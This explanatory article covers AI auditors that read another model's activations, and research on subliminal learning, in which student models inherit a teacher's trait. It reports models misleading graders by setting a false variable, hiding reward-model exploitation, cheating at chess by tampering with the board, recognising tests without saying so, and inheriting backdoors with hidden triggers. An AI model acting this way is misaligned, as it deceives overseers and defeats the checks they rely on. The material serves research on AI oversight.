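# Can an AI auditor pick up traits from the model it examines?

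## How one model audits another from its internal states

An AI audit checks a language model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or that its ordinary answers do not reveal. People used to do this by questioning the model and reading its replies. In the last few years, researchers have given part of the work to a second language model, the auditor, which inspects the examined model and reports on it. Some auditors read only text. Others, called readers, take in the numbers that the examined model computes while producing an answer and describe their content in words.

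Researchers tend to build the auditor from a copy of the model it examines, or of that model's base version, and then expose it to the examined model's internal states during training or the audit. So a trait of the examined model, such as a habit of flattering users or hiding a certain fact, might conceivably pass to the auditor. An auditor that had picked up a habit of concealment would be poorly suited to detecting concealment in another model.

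### Activations, features, reasoning traces and adapters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's activation at that layer, and it contains information the model has computed so far, including plans for later text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activation at the line break already represented the rhyme word "rabbit". The researchers then added a steering vector to that activation, which is a vector used to alter a model's behaviour.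 This one represented the change from rabbit to mouse, and in about half the attempts the rhyme changed to match.

A feature is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a small number of these directions. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, to be solved with a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Features for "ends in 91" were active while it was still reading the problem. A feature for "ends in 92" became active on the tool's output but had less influence on the answer.

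The reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. It is by far the easiest of these to read, but it can differ from the answer. In one episode, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24 in its trace but kept giving 48 as its answer.

A LoRA adapter is a small set of trained weights that researchers add to a model to make a variant of it with little computation, while the model's own weights stay frozen. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) used adapters for both the audited model and the auditor. One adapter made a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B play a word game in which it hides the word "leaf". Another turned a second copy into an auditor that answers questions about the first. Removing the adapter from either copy restores the original Qwen3-8B.

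### Two kinds of reader

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In the design introduced in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle is a copy of the examined model with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt names a layer, includes a few placeholder tokens and ends with a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The software adds the examined model's activations at the placeholders, and the oracle answers in ordinary language.

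Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models trained to play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. They took activations from exchanges in which the model had not revealed the word, and asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. The oracle had trained only on activations from the ordinary model, and it needed no further training to work on the versions with a secret word. However, it sometimes guesses, and because it was not trained to express doubt, its answers don't show which ones are wrong.

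A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being given a question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the examined model. The verbalizer turns an activation into four or five snippets of text, and the reconstructor turns that text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, on the reasoning that a description good enough to rebuild an activation must contain much of what was in it.

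The reward does not require the description to be true, and the description is often false. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be right. They read the output for themes and check what they find with other methods.

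The autoencoder has the advantage that investigators don't need to know what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language well before it began to reply, and in the Russian case even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the investigators to suspect the training data, where they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. With an oracle, someone would have had to think to ask whether the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, and the oracle could have guessed the answer from the question.

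### Why developers look inside at all

The clearest reason to audit a model from its internal states is that it can recognise a test without mentioning it. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test is a poor guide to how it will behave in use. Testers usually look for this recognition by having another model scan the reasoning trace for remarks such as "this may be an evaluation". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) defines the case this check misses, in which a model has an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not lead the model to write anything acknowledging the test.

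They cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone counting only those would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

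To test whether such awareness changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested and reran its behavioural audits. The model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean the model would behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the suspicion would help in real use too.

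Tools that read a model's activations can be used to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion that the scenario was a test. But the verbalizer's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

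The verbalizer often invents things, so a single description is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore took 50 tokens from each response, had the verbalizer describe the activation at each, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned being tested. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding use, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate of written mentions, apparently because 50 tokens cover so little of a long response.

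Donnelly and colleagues tried a harder task and got more discouraging results. They trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. They used the sign to label each exchange, then tested whether methods that read activations from before the sign appeared could predict it. On the scale they used, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At the best reading position, the activation oracle reached a median of 0.63 over four sets of prompts. The best linear probe, a simple classifier on activations, reached 0.66, and the best version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into likely words, reached 0.72.

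The two studies are compatible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared rates across groups of transcripts, and they warn against treating their measure as calibrated. Donnelly and colleagues needed the right verdict on each exchange, and they did not test a natural language autoencoder. On present evidence, a model that reads another model's internal states can probably indicate that one set of tests arouses more suspicion than another, but it cannot be relied on to determine whether the other model recognized a particular test.

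### Readers in use

Anthropic lists activation oracles among the practical tools of its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, along with sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reported that auditors had also used natural language autoencoders in the same pre-release audit, to examine the language switching and the rigged tool, among other things. Auditors also used them on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which in one case used a macro despite instructions not to and set a variable indicating that it had not. The verbalizer described the model as treating the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

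Anthropic also wants to use models' internal states to catch misbehaviour as it happens, in training and in use, and not only in audits before release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that a current focus of the company's interpretability team is monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, test and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning trace is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

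A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so constant monitoring takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so somebody has to choose which ones to describe.

Increasingly, the auditor is itself a model. In one experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The agent questioned the model, chose activations for a verbalizer (another model) to describe in text, and wrote a report. With these tools, agents could find the root of the misbehaviour without access to the training data. The audited model could influence both the verbalizer, which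 receives its activations, and the agent, which receives only text.

### What counts as disposition transfer

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Disposition transfer occurs when exposure to the examined model changes an auditor so that it behaves more like that model. An auditor can describe a trait without acquiring it. For example, it can correctly report that a model flatters its users without starting to flatter users itself.

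Because the definition is causal, it calls for a comparison between two copies of the same auditor, one with exposure and one without. The copy without exposure should not simply sit idle, since any training changes a model somewhat. It should go through the same procedure with material from a matched model that lacks the trait, ideally the examined model as it was before researchers planted the trait. Both copies then take the same behavioural tests. If $r$ is the share of tests in which a model shows the disposition, the amount of transfer is

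$$T = r(A_{\text{exposed}}) - r(A_{\text{control}}).$$

A positive $T$ counts as transfer if the examined model shows the disposition more often than the control copy does, and if $T$ is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Suppose an auditor flatters users in 10% of test conversations before training. This rises to 30% after training on a sycophantic model's activations, and to 25% after the same training on activations from a matched model without the trait. Only five percentage points of the increase are transfer, because the other 15 result from this kind of training whichever model supplies the activations.

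Training an auditor on material from the examined model can transfer a trait by changing the auditor's weights. The auditor then keeps the trait after the audit. The best-known reason to take this possibility seriously is subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mention it.

The auditor's weights stay fixed at run time, so any influence comes through the input it receives during an audit. An activation that encodes the examined model's reluctance to discuss something might affect the auditor in the way the steering vector affected the couplet. The effect ends once the activation is no longer in the input.

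Two models that descend from the same base model or the same training data will share many tendencies, even if neither has been exposed to the other. The Haiku 3.5 experiment shows how easily this could mislead. The misaligned model had learned about reward-model errors from synthetic documents on a fictitious Oxford study, and the verbalizer sometimes named that study, though its own training text didn't mention it. The verbalizer may have got the study from the misaligned model's activations. But it had also started as a copy of that model, so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, it had implicit knowledge of the documents from the beginning.

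A blind spot is something the auditor represents internally, or could detect, but does not report. Unlike the other three, it is an outcome rather than a cause, so it is easily confused with them. Training on the examined model can give an auditor a blind spot without making its general behavior any more like that model's.

### An oracle that fails to report a secret word

Suppose a model hides the word "leaf", and an oracle that reads its activations does not report the word. The reason may simply be that the activations did not contain the word or that the oracle guessed badly. If another oracle recovers the word from the same activations, they did contain it. Four explanations then remain, each with different predictions.

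| Explanation | What it supposes | Evidence that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer through training | Training on the secretive model made the oracle secretive | The oracle avoids "leaf" in ordinary conversation, with no activations in its input, and a control oracle does not |
| Influence at run time | The activations suppress the word while they are in the input | An oracle with no training on the secretive model fails on these activations, and names the word when it comes from another source |
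| Shared ancestry | Both models inherited a reluctance to say the word | An oracle that has received nothing from the secretive model already avoids the word, and one from another model family does not |
| Learned blind spot | Training changed what the oracle puts into words about activations, and not its general conduct | The word is detectable inside the oracle and missing from its answers, while its conduct elsewhere is normal |

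Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then compared how well three kinds of oracle could name the word. The base oracle had trained on activations from plain Qwen3-8B, the "own" oracle on activations from a model hiding the same word as the examined model, and the "cross" oracle on activations from a model hiding a different word. On models that gave hints freely and had trained only on the hidden-word game, the base oracle named the word 94% of the time, the cross oracle 71% and the own oracle 35%.

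A difference in base model cannot explain the gap, because all three oracles are adapters on the same Qwen3-8B. Influence from the activations at run time cannot explain it either. In another test, the researchers trained models to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and gave their activations to different oracles. The oracle that had trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle that had trained on a moon-hiding model did the reverse. If the activations themselves suppressed the words, both oracles should have failed on the same words.

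The remaining explanation is an effect of training, but it isn't yet clear which one. Simple classifiers could still identify the word in question from the oracle's internal states far more often than chance. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a classifier may learn to recognise the model that the activations came from rather than the word. Bersia and Gaintseva make this point about their classifiers on the examined models, and it plausibly applies to those on the oracles too. They got better evidence by removing the oracle's adapter from one band of layers at a time. The probability of the missing word recovered most when they removed it from middle layers 18 to 23. The word had evidently reached the oracle, and training had changed how the oracle processed it before answering.

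So the oracle acquired a blind spot from training on the examined model's activations, but it does not seem to have acquired that model's disposition. Neither says "leaf", but the examined models hinted at the word while avoiding it, and an oracle with the same disposition should still have produced clues and near-synonyms. When Bersia and Gaintseva also counted answers of that kind, the own oracle's score rose only to 51%, against 99% for the base oracle, so about half its answers were not even close. It seems instead to have learned to treat the word as background, perhaps because the word was present throughout its training whatever the right answer was.

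The evidence is indirect, and it comes from one base model and five words. Differences were smaller when the examined models refused outright instead of hinting. The effect may also depend on how strongly the secret marks the activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained their secretive models on data that was 90% ordinary chat, and they recovered the word far less often, even with an oracle that had never seen a secretive model. Bersia and Gaintseva measured what their oracles answered about activations. Settling the question would require talking to the leaf oracle about trees in autumn, without giving it any activations, to see whether it says "leaf" as readily as the base oracle does.

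## Training an auditor on the examined model's outputs

The leaf oracle was trained on activations, but developers can also train an auditor on text alone. They might fine-tune a judge or monitor on the examined model's transcripts or reasoning traces so that it learns how the model normally behaves. If the examined model has an unnoticed trait, this training could pass the trait to the auditor. The evidence for this comes from student models that learned from a teacher model, and none of those students was an auditor.

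How far that evidence applies depends on which text the auditor learns to write. If a developer puts a transcript in the auditor's input and trains it to produce a verdict that a person has supplied, the auditor reads the examined model's text but never practises writing it. The auditor does imitate the examined model if it first trains on a large body of that model's traces, predicting them token by token, or if it learns from critiques that the examined model wrote. Nearly all the student experiments tested this kind of imitation.

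### Subliminal learning step by step

Cloud, Le and colleagues first described subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

The main experiment starts with a language model and a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model that it loves owls. The model with this prompt is the teacher. The researchers ask it to continue short lists of numbers, and it replies with more numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the right format, then fine-tune the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining replies. The resulting student names the owl as its favourite animal substantially more often than the original model does. The control is a student trained on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt.

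The effect can be large. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher prompted to love cats. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, their most susceptible student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time.

The version most relevant to auditors used reasoning traces from a teacher model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. The teacher solved maths problems and wrote out its reasoning, and Cloud and colleagues kept only traces that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on those traces then gave misaligned answers to open questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026), reviewing this line of work, describes the transferred misalignment as diffuse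 and the effects as modest, so the result doesn't mean that a specific bad habit passed over intact.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed something. They had language models look for the trait in the data and read many examples themselves, but neither method reliably found it. They also found that number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained an ordinary hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to pick it up too.

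### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that is consistent with this result. If student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the core of the argument in a few lines.

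Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, and let $\theta_0 + \Delta$ be the teacher's weights once it has the trait. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by

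$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see whether this change points the same way as the teacher's, take the product of the two:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher. It points towards the teacher whenever the trait has made a first-order difference to the teacher's outputs on those prompts. The derivation doesn't depend on what the prompts are about, which is why lists of numbers can work. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step that reduced some loss, then $\Delta$ points down the slope of that loss. The student's step goes down the same slope, even though the student wasn't trained on the data that define the loss.

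The argument fails when the two models start from different base models. The gap between their outputs then includes every difference between the base models, and most of those differences are unrelated to the trait. The student also has its own matrix $J'$, so the product contains $J'^\top J$ instead of $J^\top J$ and can be positive or negative.

The theorem covers one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a whole training run in a small network that reads handwritten digits, a set-up that Cloud and colleagues had introduced. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher but learns only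 to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, so it never trains on a digit or a label. Over 100 runs, the student classified digits correctly 55% of the time on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

On 78% of the training steps, the update that copied the spare outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still copied the spare outputs as well as before. So the transfer came from many very small contributions in a fairly consistent direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for this type of network. After many steps, the term that guarantees alignment in the first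 step no longer fully determines it, but part of that term persists.

Transfer also requires the training material to reflect the relevant change in the teacher. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes while still reading digits correctly, then had students copy only the digit outputs. A narrow, fully connected network picked up about 41% of its teacher's confusion. Wider ones picked up less, and convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, picked up almost none. By analogy, whether an examined model's answers to coding questions carry a trait that appears only in personal conversations may depend on how much the two rely on the same weights.

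The theorem doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, because the owl teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt, so $\Delta$ is zero. An explanation of that case has to cover what the prompt does inside the teacher and what the student learns from the teacher's outputs.

### What the student learns from the numbers

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur et al., 2025) proposed an early explanation, token entanglement. Because of the way a model converts its final activations into words, raising the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of an unrelated token such as "087". A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to prefer owls.

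Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) and found that the trait still passed when they trained only on tokens without such a link. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the relatively rare places in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. The teachers agree at most other places, so the student can learn little there about which one it is copying. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues excluded the divergence tokens from training.

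Training on numbers can change a model's preferences even without a teacher model. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned models on uniformly random numbers. They estimated how strongly each number pushed the model towards or away from a chosen animal, then left selected numbers out of the training loss, which changed the models' reported favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds. This suggests that the connection between numbers and animals depends on fine details of the model being trained.

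Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) conclude that the student acquires a steering vector. They measured the average change that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations and the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's. During training, the student's change came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment.

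They then removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, leaving the trait prompt in place, and almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they instead removed the prompt and added the vector, the trait passed. In a trained student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the trait. If this account is right, the theorem could also apply to the owl experiment, because adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing a constant in the network. A prompted teacher would then behave roughly as if its weights had changed.

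Steering vectors could also explain why traits failed to transfer from GPT to Qwen, since different models represent the same concept with different directions. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3, each with its own vectors for a set of animals and emotions. Steering generally made a model better at predicting numbers it had produced under the same trait, but steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

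In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) asked whether the numbers a model writes are linked to its trait by meaning. For example, a model prompted to love cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. If such links carried the trait, adding random noise to the model's weights should weaken transfer. When Hadley and Gultepe used a noisy version of a model as both teacher and student, transfer became stronger, by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma 2B and 1.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. They consider this strong evidence that accidental structure in the weights plays a key role, but not proof that it is the only carrier.

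This is largely compatible with the steering-vector account, since a vector that stands for "owl" can have many meaningless side effects on numbers. But Hadley and Gultepe found the teacher's vector only in students of steered teachers, not in students of prompted ones. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each study compared the students with. Blank and colleagues used the activation change that the trait prompt caused. Hadley and Gultepe used the steering vector, which they had computed from requests such as "Tell me about" followed by an animal and applied only to the steered teachers. However, this difference doesn't explain why they also failed to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' numbers.

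The links don't seem entirely arbitrary either. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 related traits, such as colours or cities, and measured how much more likely the student became to name each of the 30. Similar traits rose together. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of green by a larger factor than the probability of emerald. In 75% of 900 evaluations, at least one other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56% at least one of these was from the same group, such as a similar hue. With 29 other traits per evaluation, some of this would happen by chance, but the clustering appeared under all 30 experimental conditions. Traits that changed the teacher's numbers in similar ways also tended to pass to each other's students, which is hard to explain if every trait leaves a random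 pattern in the numbers. Testing an auditor for the examined model's exact trait could therefore show little change even when a similar trait has grown.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. A LoRA adapter's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues trained students of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists at various ranks. Transfer was strongest at middling ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning.

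Morgulis and Hewitt got a different result when they gave the teacher a stronger preference. They trained a steering vector to make the teacher name a given animal, and added it to the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired the preference even under full fine-tuning. The method worked in Llama and Phi as well as Qwen, whereas prompting the teacher had produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models they tried. It also worked with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found inadequate.

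Feng and colleagues later found why transfer had peaked at middling ranks. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but small adapters need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily up to rank 256. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists still had almost no effect, with students naming the cat 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different lists, students acquired the preference strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning.

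They interpret low rank as a form of regularization, meaning a constraint that favours simple changes during training. Other constraints also increased transfer. At 10,000 lists, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the trait, but with a penalty on the size of its weights, it acquired the trait about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter, or more so. This is evidence against the idea that keeping the auditor close to its original weights would protect it. For each configuration, they reported the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so a developer who chose settings for other reasons might see less.

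*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images as well as text. With 100,000 lists, the average gain in the log-probability of the trait was 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256, so the adapter's rank made little difference. The claim that subliminal learning exists only under LoRA therefore no longer holds, though low-rank adapters do pick up traits from far less data.

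Nief and colleagues also found that transfer depends heavily on whether the student's prompt at test time matches its training prompt, and nobody in this dispute has contradicted that finding. They trained their students with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. At rank 32, the student of a teacher prompted to love wolves named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. Feng and colleagues used the training prompt in all their tests, so they didn't test whether changing it affects transfer.

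Nief and colleagues traced the effect to the shared prompt. Most of the effect remained when they switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when they switched it off only there.

They also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took activations from a student with the trait, running with the Qwen prompt, and inserted them into the original model, which had no adapter and a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. Copying the output of the feed-forward blocks in the first half of the layers was enough to reproduce the student's preference. This worked at many positions in the text but not at the last token before the answer, apparently because attention has to process the signal first. The result is also evidence for the run-time route, because the preference reached a model with unchanged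 weights through activations alone.

### How much data transfer needs

The number of examples a student needs depends on what kind of teacher output it is trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the token sampled from the teacher at each position, while distillation from probabilities uses the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a simplified setting where the teacher's trait is a known steering vector and the student learns only a vector of its own. The student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred examples with full probabilities, but remained well short of it even after tens of thousands with sampled tokens.

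A small dataset evidently contains the information about the trait, but noise makes it hard to learn. Some components of the trait only faintly affect which numbers the teacher writes, so the student has to train for a long time to pick them up. Sampling the tokens adds random error to those same components, and long training amplifies the error along with the signal. More examples average the error out, but repeating the old ones can't, because they contain the same errors each time. New replies to the same prompts worked as well as new prompts, so using only a few audit scenarios may not limit transfer if a developer generates many transcripts from them.

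Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern in full language-model students. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists produced less transfer than two passes over 25,800. Another explanation they offer is that a student can memorize a small dataset but has to learn the general pattern behind the numbers in a large one. Both explanations may be right. Either way, the number of different examples matters more than the length of training.

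### Traits more complicated than a favourite animal

A preference for owls is very different from the traits that would damage an audit, such as concealing facts or cheating. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested four harder cases, each with a student and teacher that shared a Qwen3.5 or Qwen3.6 base model.

| What the teacher could do or tended to do | What the student trained on | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
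|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a random neural network (share of variance explained) | Word lists and everyday answers, without digits | 0.27 for a simple linear formula | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Count letters in a phrase | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% for the original model | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answer in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number lists | 0.0% on prompts with male names | 23.5% | 95.5% |
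| Cheat at chess | Number lists | 10.9% for the original model | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

The chess experiment tests the disposition closest to one that an auditor's developers would care about. The model plays against a chess engine and can win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. The researchers steered the teacher to cheat and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, while control students, whose teachers were unsteered or steered with random vectors, did so in at most 7.3%. The exact rate is uncertain because the experiment used three students and only 64 episodes for each, but the gap is wide enough that this uncertainty matters little.

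The French example is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The student's training data contained neither names nor French, yet the student partly acquired both the behaviour and its trigger. It also responded to names the teacher had never trained on. An auditor with such a backdoor could behave normally in every check that left out the trigger.

These results needed favourable conditions. In the random-network, main backdoor and chess experiments, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When the student of the random network trained on sampled text instead, it learned only the answer format. The backdoor did pass through sampled text, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the French rate peaked at 17.0%. Letter counting passed through sampled text without special measures, at 44.1%, and rose to 59.8%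 when the researchers restricted the adapters to the attention layers, which is not standard practice. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, not as an estimate of how often it would. They used measurable stand-ins because scheming and secret loyalties are hard to elicit and measure reliably.

The experiments also show that the steering-vector account is incomplete, because the student learned something more general than a single vector added at one layer. When the researchers trained a steering vector directly on the random-network task, it matched the student on ordinary inputs, explaining 0.39 of the variance. On inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training, the variance explained fell to 0.11 for the vector but only to 0.29 for the student.

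### Transfer between model families

If an auditor comes from a different model family, hidden signals of this kind seem to have little effect on it. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on text from the Qwen teacher that could count letters. Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% before training. It was able to learn the task, since training on it directly raised its score to 80.9%. However, Cloud and colleagues saw traits pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. Feng and colleagues also observed weak transfer between unrelated base models.

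Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that ordinary-looking answers could pass a teacher's fondness for a country, religion or politician to students from other model families, even after filtering for references to that subject. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies attribute this to subtle traces of meaning, which people and language models can often identify when they read the data. Their own results support this explanation. If it is right, phantom transfer is a faint form of ordinary learning from content, which doesn't require the teacher and student to share a starting point.

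Unlike lists of numbers, the transcripts used to train an auditor have meaningful content, and a developer who wants the auditor to recognise bad behaviour will deliberately leave examples of it in. An auditor that learns to reproduce transcripts of a flattering model can learn flattery from the flattering passages. Using a different base model for the auditor prevents most of the transfer of traits through hidden patterns in the text, but it does not reduce what the auditor can learn from the text's meaning.

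### What this implies for auditors

Many readers, including the activation oracles described earlier, are LoRA adapters on the examined model's own base. An auditor built this way and trained to imitate the examined model's text would share that model's starting point, as the theorem requires, and would use the kind of adapter that picks up traits most easily. This suggests that the auditor could acquire the examined model's dispositions, but the inference comes from student models and still needs to be tested on an auditor.

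The inference is weakest for auditors that learn only to give verdicts. If people supply the verdicts, the auditor isn't copying the examined model, and the theorem doesn't apply to its training. There is more reason for concern if the verdicts come from the examined model or a close relative with the same trait, even though a verdict contains very little text. Feng and colleagues also studied a method called logit-linear selection, in which the model with the trait need not write any of the training data. They take an existing collection of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better, and keep the pairs where a trait prompt most increases the model's relative preference for the better answer. Students trained on the selected pairs could acquire the trait. By the same logic, a judge might acquire something from the examined model's choices alone.

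An auditor that starts as an exact copy of the examined model, rather than of its base, already has the examined model's dispositions before training. The two match because of shared ancestry, so comparing the auditor before and after training would show no transfer.

Transfer is harder to notice because it depends on the prompt. An auditor will usually have much the same instructions in training and in use, which is the matched condition in which the wolf student named the wolf half the time. Checking that auditor in ordinary conversation would test it in the mismatched condition, where most of the preference disappeared. The test suggested earlier for the leaf oracle, a conversation about trees with no activations in the input, has the same weakness, so it would be worth running both with and without the oracle's usual audit prompt.

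## Training an auditor on the examined model's activations

A judge trained to imitate transcripts copies the examined model's words. A reader instead takes the model's activations as input and learns its answers from another source, so the theorem about students that copy a teacher doesn't directly cover it. Depending on the design, the examined model can still affect training by supplying the reader's starting weights, the activations it trains on, or the standard used to reward it.

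### How an activation oracle learns

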